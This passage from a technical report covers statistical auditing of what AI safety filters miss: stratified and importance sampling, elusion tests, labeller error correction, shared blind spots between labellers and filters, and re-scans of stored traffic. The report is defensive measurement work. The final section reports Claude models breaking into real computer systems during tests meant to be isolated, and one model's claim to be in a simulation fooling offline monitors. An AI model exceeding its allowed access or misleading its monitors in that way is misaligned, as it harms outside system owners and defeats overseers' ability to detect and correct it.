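An exchange that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a leak than one that scored near zero, so it seems wasteful to read both at the same rate. Stratified sampling divides the passed traffic into groups, called strata, usually by score, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h items and reviewers find k_h leaks among the n_h they read, then

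estimated leaks = sum over all strata of N_h × k_h/n_h.

This is correct on average however the operator divides the labels, so long as every stratum gets some. The division affects only the size of the chance error. If p_h is the true leak rate in stratum h, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is approximately

variance ≈ sum over all strata of N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

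The variance is lowest when the number of labels given to each stratum is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, where p_h is the fraction of its items that are leaks. When leaks are rare, this is close to √(N_h × L_h), where L_h is the number of leaks in the stratum.

Suppose the 475,000 passed exchanges nearest the threshold contain 60 of the 100 leaks, and the other 9,025,000 contain 40. Leaks are then about 28 times as common near the threshold, but the formula gives those exchanges a reading rate only about five times that of the others. With 100,000 labels, about 22% should go to the exchanges near the threshold. The table compares this with other ways to divide the labels.

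| Share of labels near the threshold | Leaks found, on average | Standard error of the estimated 100 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (same as a simple random sample) | 1.1 | 97 |
| 22% (optimal) | 3.1 | 77 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 88 |
| 90% | 11.4 | 191 |
| 100% | 12.6 | Not applicable: the estimate is 60, not 100 |

The best division cuts the variance by about 38%. This is useful, since a simple random sample would need 160,000 labels to match it, but a standard error of 77 on an estimate of 100 is still poor. The gain is modest because the 40 leaks scattered through nine million low-scoring exchanges account for more than three quarters of the remaining variance. Even if the operator already knew exactly how many leaks were near the threshold, and reviewers used all 100,000 labels on the rest, the standard error would be 60.

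Stratifying helps more when the score ranks the leaks better. If 95 of the 100 leaks were near the threshold, the optimal allocation would give half the sample to each stratum and cut the variance by 81%. Operators rarely know how well the score ranks the leaks before doing the audit.

The table also shows why the number of leaks found is a bad way to judge an audit. The 90% division finds ten times as many as a simple random sample, and reviewers would probably prefer it for that reason. But it leaves only 10,000 labels for the nine million other exchanges, so each leak found there counts for about 900. In about 96% of such audits, reviewers would find none there, estimate around 60 leaks in total, and put first-stage recall near 94%. In most of the rest, they would find one, estimate around 960, and put recall near 48%. The estimates average out to 100 leaks over many audits, but a team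 that does only one can't rely on that average. The team can protect itself by applying the rule of three to the low-scoring stratum alone. If reviewers find no leaks in 10,000 items there, the stratum could still contain up to about 2,700 a day.

Reviewing only traffic that scores near the threshold is worse, because the error doesn't average out over repeated audits. Reviewers would keep reporting a recall of 94% even if the missed harms further below the threshold grew from 40 to 4,000. The first stage is confident and wrong about those cases, as the word filter of Majhi and colleagues was about most of the unfamiliar attacks that got past it.

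Other ways of picking likely misses have the same limit. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used Bluesky's public data to build test sets for moderation models. One set is 1,000 posts drawn at random, and another is the 1,000 unflagged posts closest in meaning to posts that Bluesky had flagged. The second set is a sensible place to look for missed harm because it probably contains much more of it than the random set, but its leak rate can't be used to estimate missed harm across the whole network. It also leaves out harmful posts that resemble nothing Bluesky has flagged.

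Stratifying works well with random escalation. In the running example, escalating 5% of exchanges near the threshold and 1% of everything else would take 114,000 checks a day and find about 102 leaks in 30 days, with a relative standard error of 13%. Spreading the same number of checks evenly would raise the error to 17%. Because every exchange has at least a 1% chance of being escalated, no leak found counts for more than 100 in the estimate.

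### Letting the score set the odds

Every item in a stratum has the same chance of selection. Importance sampling instead gives each item its own chance, which rises smoothly with its score, and then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system of this kind that estimates every day how much of what people see on a platform breaks its rules.

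Each item gets a sampling weight that depends on its risk score from the platform's safety models and on how many times people saw it. The designers can adjust how much each factor counts. If neither counts, the draw is roughly uniform. Giving the risk score more influence raises the share of violations in the sample, but it can reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same accuracy. This happens especially when a few items have very high scores and most have very low ones, because a violation that had a tiny chance of selection gets a very large weight in the estimate if it is drawn. The 90% division above did badly for the same reason.

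New content sometimes has no risk score yet. This system gives it a stand-in value, such as the day's median score, so that it can still be sampled. Otherwise the audit would miss everything the scoring software had failed to score. The score determines only how likely an item is to be sampled. A large language model then labels the sampled items, so a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

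Counting views makes sense on a social network, where a harmful post that a million people see matters more than one that nobody sees. In a chat service, usually only one person sees each reply, so counting exchanges is reasonable. The system also records where each sampled item appeared and in which countries, so analysts can estimate the figure for one country without drawing a new sample. An operator could break down a chat audit by language or product in the same way, but 30 leaks across ten languages would average only three per language.

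### How many labels stratifying saves in practice

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) tested stratified sampling on a filter whose misses could be counted, to find out whether social media companies could afford to report recall to European regulators. The test data, CivilComments, contain about 1.7 million comments from news sites, and human annotators labeled about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter, built for the test, removes any comment that contains at least one of ten words.

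The filter removed about 57,000 comments, and 58% of those were toxic. Its recall was 33%, and 4.1% of the comments it passed were toxic. Its accuracy, the share of all comments it treated correctly, was nearly 95%, because most comments are harmless and it passed most of them.

The researchers then treated the labels as hidden and calculated how many they would have to reveal to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. That margin of error would put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. For the stratified samples, they trained the language model RoBERTa to score comments for toxicity and sorted the passed comments by score into eight groups of equal size. They revealed 50 labels in each group as a pilot to estimate how much the group's labels varied, then used the optimal formula to allocate the remaining labels among the groups.

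| Margin of error, relative to the 4.1% | Labels, simple random sample | Labels, stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,247 | about 940 |
| 10% | 8,986 | about 3,758 |
| 5% | 35,942 | about 15,025 |

Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by about 58%. Even a much simpler scoring model, based only on which words a comment contains, cut the number from 2,247 to about 1,242. With perfect knowledge of where the toxic comments were, 353 labels would have been enough, so there was room to improve. Groups of equal size worked better than groups covering equal score ranges, and using too many groups wasted labels on pilot samples.

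An operator with a good first stage shouldn't expect savings this large. The study's filter was a list of ten words, and the model that formed the groups was far better at recognising toxic comments, so it could find most of what the filter missed. An operator who groups traffic by the first stage's own score is relying on the same score that let the leaks through.

The pilot would also give the operator almost no useful information when leaks are rare. Even among the exchanges nearest the threshold in the running example, reviewers would have to read about 7,900 to find one leak, so fifty pilot labels per group would almost certainly find none in any group. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless comment to each pilot so that every group gets some labels. Without any real leaks, the pilot results would be the same for every group, and the method would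 give each group the same number of labels. An operator would do better to divide the labels using leaks found in earlier audits.

Rarer harms also require more labels in total. Estimating any small rate to within 20% of its value takes a simple random sample with about 96 harmful examples. That means a couple of thousand labels for toxic comments at 4.1%, but about 9.1 million for leaks at one in 95,000, or 96 days of escalating a random 1% of traffic. Wei and colleagues' paid annotator labeled about 600 comments an hour. At that speed, even the 285,000 labels needed to support 90% recall with no leaks found would take 475 hours, and chat exchanges would probably take longer because they are usually longer than comments.

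The researchers also tried the method on six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They looked for personal attacks among the comments moderators had left up. The classifier that formed the groups was trained on a different community, and stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. In r/politics, 7% of the remaining comments were personal attacks and estimated recall was 9.9%. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% were attacks and estimated recall was 83.6%.

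These recall figures are upper bounds, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as an attack. This matters most for r/legaladvice, whose moderators removed 7.65% of all comments, many of them for being off topic. If only a tenth of all the subreddit's removals were attacks, its recall would be about 34%.

The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. Each community's estimate comes from 400 labels, so the 1.5% for r/legaladvice represents six comments. The paper gives it a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. But the paper calculates that estimating the rate to within a fifth would take 5,027 labels, and 400 labels can't give a more precise estimate than 5,027. Scaling from that calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.4%, which would put the upper-bound recall between about 76% and 93% instead of the published 81% to 86%. The gap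 between r/legaladvice and r/politics is too large for the wider intervals to explain, but the smaller differences between communities are less certain than they appear.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers faced the problem of missed items long before anyone filtered chatbot traffic. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, often from collections of hundreds of thousands of emails. Search terms or a classifier pick out the likely ones, people review those, and nobody reads the rest. In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) argue that content moderation is the same type of problem, since both tasks require finding a very high proportion of a rare category, and they adapt legal review methods to moderation.

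Lawyers check for missed documents with an elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample from the "null set", which contains the documents the search didn't find and those reviewers judged irrelevant. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate, the equivalent of a leak rate. Multiplying it by the size of the null set gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that a federal court required such a test in *City of Rockford* (2018) and found the burden proportionate even though the parties were using ordinary keyword searches.

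A patent dispute over portable fans shows how the test works and how people misread it. Favro, the court's special master, ruled on the results in a July 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. Deal Genius had read 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full null set of 662,502 documents would contain about 530 relevant ones. (With only two finds, the 95% range is about 70 to 2,000.) Deal Genius then ran one more search at O2COOL's request and found 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

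Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. The order was sensible because another search would cost so little, but the 28 missing documents are not evidence against the sample. Deal Genius drew 2,397 random documents from a null set that then held about 590,000. A sample of that size would include none of any particular 28 documents about 89% of the time. The sample had already indicated that hundreds of documents were probably missing, though it could not show which ones.

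His stronger objection is that the null set probably included hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the period in dispute. Irrelevant material like this lowers the elusion rate without reducing the number of documents missed. Similarly, if a chat operator's harmless traffic doubles, its leak rate roughly halves even though the number of leaks stays the same.

A search can also have a low elusion rate and terrible recall, because the elusion rate doesn't account for how many relevant documents the search found. Favro cites a glossary by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack for this point. A search that misses 530 relevant documents has a recall of 79% if it finds 2,000 and 9% if it finds 54, but its elusion rate could be 0.08% in both cases.

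The order gives 2% as an example of a benchmark below which the parties might agree to stop searching. In the running example, a first stage that was switched off would escalate nothing, yet its leak rate would be 0.01%, well below that benchmark. The samples lawyers typically read, between 1,000 and 2,400 documents, are also too small here. A sample of 2,400 gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. Finding no leaks in 2,400 passed exchanges would still be consistent with nearly 12,000 leaks a day and first-stage recall as low as 7%.

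*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, explains part of the test's appeal. When relevant documents are very rare, estimating recall takes a burdensomely large random sample, and an elusion rate is easier to obtain and understand. But reporting an elusion rate doesn't make recall easier to estimate. Another ACEDS article, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged relevant and those they have judged irrelevant.

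The same advice applies to a cascade. An audit of passed traffic can't find the 45 harmful exchanges that the second stage wrongly clears each day, because they aren't in that traffic. Anyone estimating the recall of the whole cascade also has to sample the cleared exchanges, where roughly one in 11,000 is harmful.

### Below-the-line tests in banks

Banks also use two-stage filters. Software raises an alert when a transaction looks unusual enough, and investigators examine the alerts and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Many banks check the alert threshold with below-the-line testing, in which investigators examine a sample of transactions that fell just short of it. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (Hong Kong Monetary Authority, 2024) lists this test, and the matching test just above the threshold, among the common methods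 for tuning thresholds.

This is the near-threshold sample again, and it suits its purpose. A bank deciding whether to lower its threshold needs to know what it would find just below the current one. If half the sampled transactions are suspicious, the threshold is too high, and the bank can conclude this without estimating its total misses.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, describes how U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number that its roughly 30 investigators could handle. From 2007, the bank also tested transactions that fell below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions examined in these tests over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead.

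According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), the tests regularly found that between 25% and 80% of the sampled transactions should have been reported. The bank later re-examined six months of activity without the faulty practices, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports. Its parent company agreed to pay $528 million in penalties, and FinCEN's settlement added $70 million.

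The later review also shows why below-the-line results shouldn't be extrapolated to alerts further from the line. About 9% of the additional alerts led to reports, compared with an average of 50% in the earlier tests. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different years and the review probably took in a wider range of alerts, but one would expect the rate to drop as investigators move away from the line. Applying the 50% rate to all 24,179 alerts would have predicted about 12,000 reports, nearly six times the real number. In a chat filter, extrapolation can also underestimate the harm, because an effective disguise puts harmful exchanges far below the line, outside the range that a below-the-line test covers.

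One bank in the HKMA report does something closer to a true audit. A machine learning model scores the bank's alerts, closes the low-risk ones automatically and sends the others to investigators. Staff check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage that the model closed wrongly. This measures the model's mistakes, but the sample can't include transactions that never raised an alert.

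## Labelling the sample: reviewer error and shared blind spots

The audit calculations so far assume that every label is correct, but labellers make mistakes. When leaks are rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can make the estimated leak rate far too high. Labellers can also miss the same disguised harms that the first stage missed, so the audit undercounts leaks.

### How false alarms swamp the count

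With 1% random escalation in the running example, 30 days of sampling yields 2,850,000 passed exchanges, about 30 of which are leaks. Suppose a language model labels them all with excellent accuracy, flagging 95% of the leaks and only 0.1% of the harmless exchanges. It would find about 28 leaks and raise about 2,850 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

An operator who counted every flag as a leak would estimate about 9,600 leaks a day instead of 100, and first-stage recall would appear to be 9% instead of 90%. False alarms add about 2,850 flags whether the sample contains 30 leaks or none. The labeller's misses matter much less, because missing 5% of the leaks lowers the estimate by only 5%.

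### Correcting for a known error rate

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Write p for the true leak rate, r for the labeller's recall and f for its false positive rate. The share of the sample that it flags, q, is made up of true finds and false alarms:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

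p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f).

In the example, the operator subtracts the 2,850 expected false alarms from 2,878 flags and divides the remaining 28 by 0.949, which gives about 30 leaks. This correction is accurate because the operator knows f exactly. The table shows how the estimate changes if the true value of f is still 0.1% but the operator assumes a slightly different one.

| False positive rate the operator assumes | Estimated leaks a day | First-stage recall appears to be |
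|---|---|---|
| 0.090% | 1,100 | 45% |
| 0.099% | 200 | 82% |
| 0.100% (correct) | 100 | 90% |
| 0.101% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.110% | Below zero | 100%, if the operator rounds up to zero |

An error of one false alarm per 100,000 items is enough to double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Researchers commonly round negative results up to zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. In a filter audit, though, this rounding makes the filter appear to have no leaks.

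The operator can't measure f precisely enough to avoid this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula for the corrected estimate. When positives are very rare it reduces to roughly

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + f(1 − f)/m] ÷ (r − f)²,

where n is the size of the sample and m is the number of known harmless items that the operator used to measure f. With 10,000 such items, the standard error is more than 3,000 leaks a day, on an estimate of 100. Bringing the contribution from f down to 100 leaks a day would take about ten million items. Even if the operator somehow knew f exactly, random variation in the number of false alarms would leave a standard error of about 188 leaks a day, compared with 18 if every label were correct.

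Borrowing f from other material is riskier still. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the calibration examples have a different mix from the sample, provided that the labeller's error rates depend only on whether an item is truly positive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. He had one language model judge biology answers written by two others, and scored the judge by recall minus false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's.

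A filter operator could easily make this mistake by measuring f on escalated exchanges, because those already have labels. Harmless exchanges that the first stage escalated tend to look suspicious, so the labeller probably flags more of them than it would in ordinary traffic. The operator would then subtract too many false alarms and conclude that there were no leaks.

Fiedler recommends checking the judge's score before trusting a corrected estimate. That is good advice when positives are common, but the labeller in the running example scores 0.949 and its corrected estimate is still useless.

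### Checking every flag again

It is practical to use the labeller to find candidates and have someone else decide. In the example, the labeller raises about 96 flags a day, which one person could check in under five hours at three minutes each. If those checks were perfect, about 28 leaks would remain at the end of the month, with no false alarms to subtract.

The second check has to be very accurate, because every item it covers already looked harmful to one labeller. A reviewer who wrongly upheld 1% of the false alarms would add about 28 false leaks and double the estimate. The operator should therefore send the upheld flags, fewer than 60 a month here, to at least one more expert who doesn't know what the others decided.

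As with any first stage, the operator can set the labeller's cutoff low. A cutoff that tripled the false positive rate to 0.3% would mean about 286 checks a day, which may be worthwhile if it raises the labeller's recall.

The operator also has to look at exchanges the labeller didn't flag, because a labelling model followed by a human check is itself a cascade with its own leaks. Reading unflagged exchanges at random gives only a loose upper bound on what the labeller missed. If reviewers read 10,000 and find nothing, the sample could still contain about 855 missed leaks, when the true total is 30. It makes more sense to stratify this reading by the labeller's score, as with the passed traffic, and to measure the labeller's recall separately on known harmful examples.

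### How accurate model labellers are

The best recent evidence on model labellers comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compared an automated evaluator with human labels on 600 attempts to jailbreak AI models. The evaluator used three prompts to GPT-5.4-mini to score whether a reply complied, stayed on topic and contained specific harmful content. It agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of attempts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones (33% in biology).

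A false positive rate of 2.3% would produce about 65,000 false alarms in the running example's monthly sample. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer, because every item in this test was a reply to an attack. The miss rate is more worrying, since leaks are often replies to attacks too.

The human labellers also made mistakes. Two people who labelled the same items agreed fairly closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). But reviewers later re-examined all 84 disagreements between the evaluator and the original labels, without seeing either verdict. They changed 16 of the 74 apparent misses to "not jailbroken" and found that two of the ten apparent false alarms were real jailbreaks. They didn't recheck items on which the evaluator and the original labeller had agreed, so any mistakes the two shared are still in the results.

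One part of this test closely resembles an audit for rare leaks. Among 100 randomly chosen replies from GPT-5.5, the original labellers marked five as successful jailbreaks and the evaluator marked two others. The blind second check rejected all seven. A team that relied on one round of human labelling would have reported a 5% success rate when the best available estimate was zero.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels also distort the error rates a team measures for its model labeller. In FAR.AI's test, the evaluator's measured miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6% after the second check.

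Other labellers err in other directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four labellers on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of its flags were wrong. Three small general-purpose language models caught 6%, 17% and 65%. These models are much weaker than current frontier models, so the result is mainly a reason not to choose a labeller because it is cheap. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model labeller matched the original human labels on 86.4% of texts in a hate-speech collection. It labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as non-hateful.

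A model labeller may also refuse to answer. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested models as judges of human-rights violations, found that one judge's safety filter refused a disproportionate share of the cases that did contain violations. If an audit's software records refusals as "harmless" or drops those items, the audit will undercount missed harms, so a person should label every item the model refuses.

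### Blind spots the labeller shares with the filter

All the corrections above assume that the labeller has a reasonable chance of recognising a leak. That may be false if the labeller resembles the first stage. Both may work from the same policy text, which omits a type of harm or describes it badly. Both may have learned from the same examples, none of which contained the disguise that attackers now use. Or both may read only the last few messages, when the attacker has spread the request over twenty.

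Suppose 70 of the 100 daily leaks use a disguise that neither the first stage nor the labeller recognises. Even with a perfect check of every flag, the audit would find only the other 30 and put first-stage recall at about 97%. If the disguise spread and those 70 became 700, true recall would fall to 55% while the audit still gave 97%. A larger sample would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about content moderation, where the check on the system fails unnoticed when the filter, the second review and the audit all misread a policy in the same way.

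Random escalation to the cascade's own second stage is particularly prone to shared blind spots. If the operator trained the first stage on the second stage's verdicts, the first stage has learned to copy those verdicts, including the wrong ones.

Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.21) for k judges, stays below 4.8 however many judges an operator adds. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among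 models with the same developer or base architecture.

### Testing for a shared blind spot

One way to check for blind spots is to relabel the sample with a model from another developer, giving it a separately written policy and a longer stretch of the conversation. Any confirmed leak that this model finds and the usual labeller missed reveals a blind spot. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that there are no blind spots, since both may miss the same harms. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that even a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not make a model's errors much more distinctive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge tended to be wrong on the same items. Those tests covered general ability and grading, though, and models might differ more on disguised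 requests for weapons help.

Subject experts are a better check if they can read the full conversation, including tool calls and decoded text, without seeing any scores. They can't read enough random traffic to find leaks at one in 95,000, so a more practical task is to read a few hundred unflagged conversations of the kinds most likely to fool a model, such as very long ones or those containing encoded text. A single harmful exchange that the labeller cleared is enough to show that the audit's figure is too optimistic, although this method doesn't give a leak rate.

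The operator can also mix known misses into the labeller's queue. These are harmful exchanges that got past the first stage but were found another way. They have to be misses because a labeller that shares the first stage's blind spots will still do well on the harmful exchanges the first stage caught. Suppose the labeller flags 98% of known catches but only 45 of 60 known misses, or 75% (95% range 63% to 84%). The operator should then divide the confirmed leaks by 0.75. In the running example, 28 confirmed leaks would become about 37 in the sample, or 124 a day, and first-stage recall would be 88%.

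That still leaves out disguises nobody has discovered. The examples also stop being a good test once labellers have trained on them, because those labellers will pass without necessarily getting better at anything else.

### People looking for something rare

Human reviewers also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) established the effect by having people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Professionals show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

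*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that the rarity of targets made people demand much more evidence before saying a target was present (a standardised effect of 1.80, which is very large), but didn't reliably change how well they could tell targets from other things. This estimate may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results.

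Nearly all of this research is about images, and few of the experiments made targets rarer than 1%, so we can't take a miss rate from it for people checking chat logs. Reviewers might even make the opposite error and raise more false alarms as harmful messages become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people stretched its definition to include more borderline items. Deciding whether a message is harmful is a similar task.

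Using a model to pick candidates helps because it raises the harmful share of what reviewers see from one item in 95,000 to about 1%. Even at 1%, reviewers might miss 30% of the real leaks, as Wolfe's searchers did. The audit would then confirm about 20 leaks instead of 28, and first-stage recall would appear to be 93%.

Mixing in known positives can reduce these misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a T or an O among similar shapes and added trials with known targets. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, all the added targets were of one type, and people got no better at finding the other type. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the targets they had seen most often, which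 may explain this result.

An audit team should therefore vary its known positives and include unusual disguises. If they are all plain requests for bomb instructions, reviewers may get better only at spotting plain requests. In the running example, adding 300 known positives to the month's 2,878 flags would make about 10% of the queue harmful. The team can then use the share of known positives that reviewers catch to correct for the harms they miss, as long as it leaves the added items out of the leak count. Adding known harmless items that look suspicious would show whether reviewers were applying the definition of harm too broadly.

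The evidence that inserting known positives makes reviewers more alert is mixed. Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, but mainly to train and monitor staff. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Even if known positives don't make reviewers more alert, they can still be used to measure how much reviewers miss.

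### Traffic that nobody may read

Reviewers can't read some of the passed traffic. A business customer's contract may forbid the operator to keep conversations, or privacy law may restrict who can read them. In the earlier example, such customers accounted for 40 of the 100 daily leaks, so an audit could find only the other 60. Suppose these customers generate 20% of passed traffic. Any estimate for the whole service then depends on what the operator assumes about that 20%.

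| Assumed leak rate in unread traffic, compared with the rest | Total leaks a day | First-stage recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60 | 94% |
| The same | 75 | 92% |
| Five times as high | 135 | 87% |
| Ten times as high | 210 | 81% |

An operator that leaves unread traffic out of the leak count but keeps its catches in the total is in effect choosing the top row. If it reports recall only for readable traffic, it has to remove the unread customers' catches too. If it reports recall for the whole service, it should publish the range and the assumptions behind it. The direction of the error isn't obvious. People with something to hide may prefer a channel that nobody reads, but business customers may be better vetted than the public.

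If the contract allows automated checks, the operator can label a random sample while each exchange is still in memory and keep only the counts. Nobody can then recheck the flagged exchanges, so false alarms stay in the counts. A 1% sample of this traffic would produce about 570 false alarms a month and 11 true finds. If leaks in this traffic rose fivefold, the monthly count would go from about 581 to 627, while chance alone typically moves it by about 24. The operator could therefore detect little besides a very large change.

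When the operator can't label a random sample of a customer's traffic, the customer's own staff often can, following the operator's instructions and returning only the totals. Some customers might let the operator's reviewers read a sample, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If messages between people are end-to-end encrypted, the service can't run even the first stage on its servers, so it should list this traffic as unscreened and leave it out when calculating the filter's recall.

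Agarwal and colleagues argue that a platform should decide what would make a check uninformative before it extracts any data. An operator could apply this to unread traffic by setting a limit in advance, such as 10% of everything the first stage passes. If unread traffic exceeded that limit, the operator would publish recall only for the traffic it could read, with no single figure for the whole service.

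## Finding misses by other means: re-scans, reports, seeded tests and account history

A random audit can estimate the leak rate, but it finds few of the leaks. In the running example, escalating a random 1% of passed traffic finds about 30 of a month's 3,000 leaks. Operators can look for misses in other ways, some of which find far more. But the misses found in these ways are rarely a random sample, so operators can't use them to estimate the total as they can with an audit.

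| Source | What it finds | What it can prove | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scan of stored traffic | Leaks that a stronger or later classifier recognises | A minimum number of leaks | Leaks that the new classifier also misses |
| User reports | Misses that someone noticed and reported | A maximum for recall | That recall is high |
| Seeded tests | Faults and weak spots, using prepared examples | Recall on the kinds of harm seeded | Recall on other kinds |
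| Bug bounties and threat intelligence | Methods that beat the filter | That a method works | How often people use it |
| Account history | Other exchanges by someone already caught | How much that person got through | Anything about people never caught |

### Re-scanning stored traffic

A live filter has to check every exchange while the user waits, so it can't be very slow or expensive. A re-scan runs later on stored conversations, so it can use a larger model, read each conversation to the end, and search for disguises that were unknown when the conversation took place.

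Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that classifiers used for "offline monitoring" can outperform live ones because they don't have the same limits on delay and computation. Anthropic thought they might identify jailbreaks in real use or measure how often people discovered new ones.

Nine months later, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse because the results weren't actionable enough to make it a priority. It didn't elaborate, but this may be partly because false alarms would far outnumber real leaks. If a re-scan of the running example's passed traffic flagged just 0.1% of harmless exchanges, staff would have to sort through about 9,500 false alarms a day to find at most 100 leaks. They would also confirm each leak only after the user had received the answer.

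Anthropic has continued to use offline monitoring. Its description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, lists the technique as an extra layer alongside the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, extends it to most other internal use of AI agents, where the concern is what the agents themselves might do.

One of two large re-scans that year covered traffic that no live classifier had screened. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting switched off both Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of flagged traffic on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

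The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could run a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message those people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

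This re-scan covered everything, so it has no sampling error, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much harm Sonnet 5 misses. The Next Web doesn't mention staff reading any of the transcripts that the model cleared, which would have been a partial check. Still, the task was probably easier than re-scanning ordinary passed traffic. These contractors had no classifier to get past, so they had less need to disguise a harmful request. Harmful requests that get through a working filter are harder to recognise, because one classifier has already missed them.

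The other re-scan looked for harm done by AI models. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to its assessment of these incidents (Anthropic, 2026), it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. An automated search had selected those transcripts by looking for tests that might have had internet access, but it missed some. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident.

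Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts with a cascade. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is a useful but weak check, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The designers also knew about the four when they built the search. A better reason to trust the search is that a model can't attack an outside system without contacting it, and contact usually leaves an address in the transcript. Requests for weapons help don't leave such a trace, so a re-scan of chat traffic can't use such a simple first stage.

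Even a stronger classifier can make the same mistake as the live one. When Anthropic tried its new offline monitors on the known incidents, they missed the one involving the model Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A chat user who presents a dangerous request as fiction might get past both a live filter and a re-scan in the same way.

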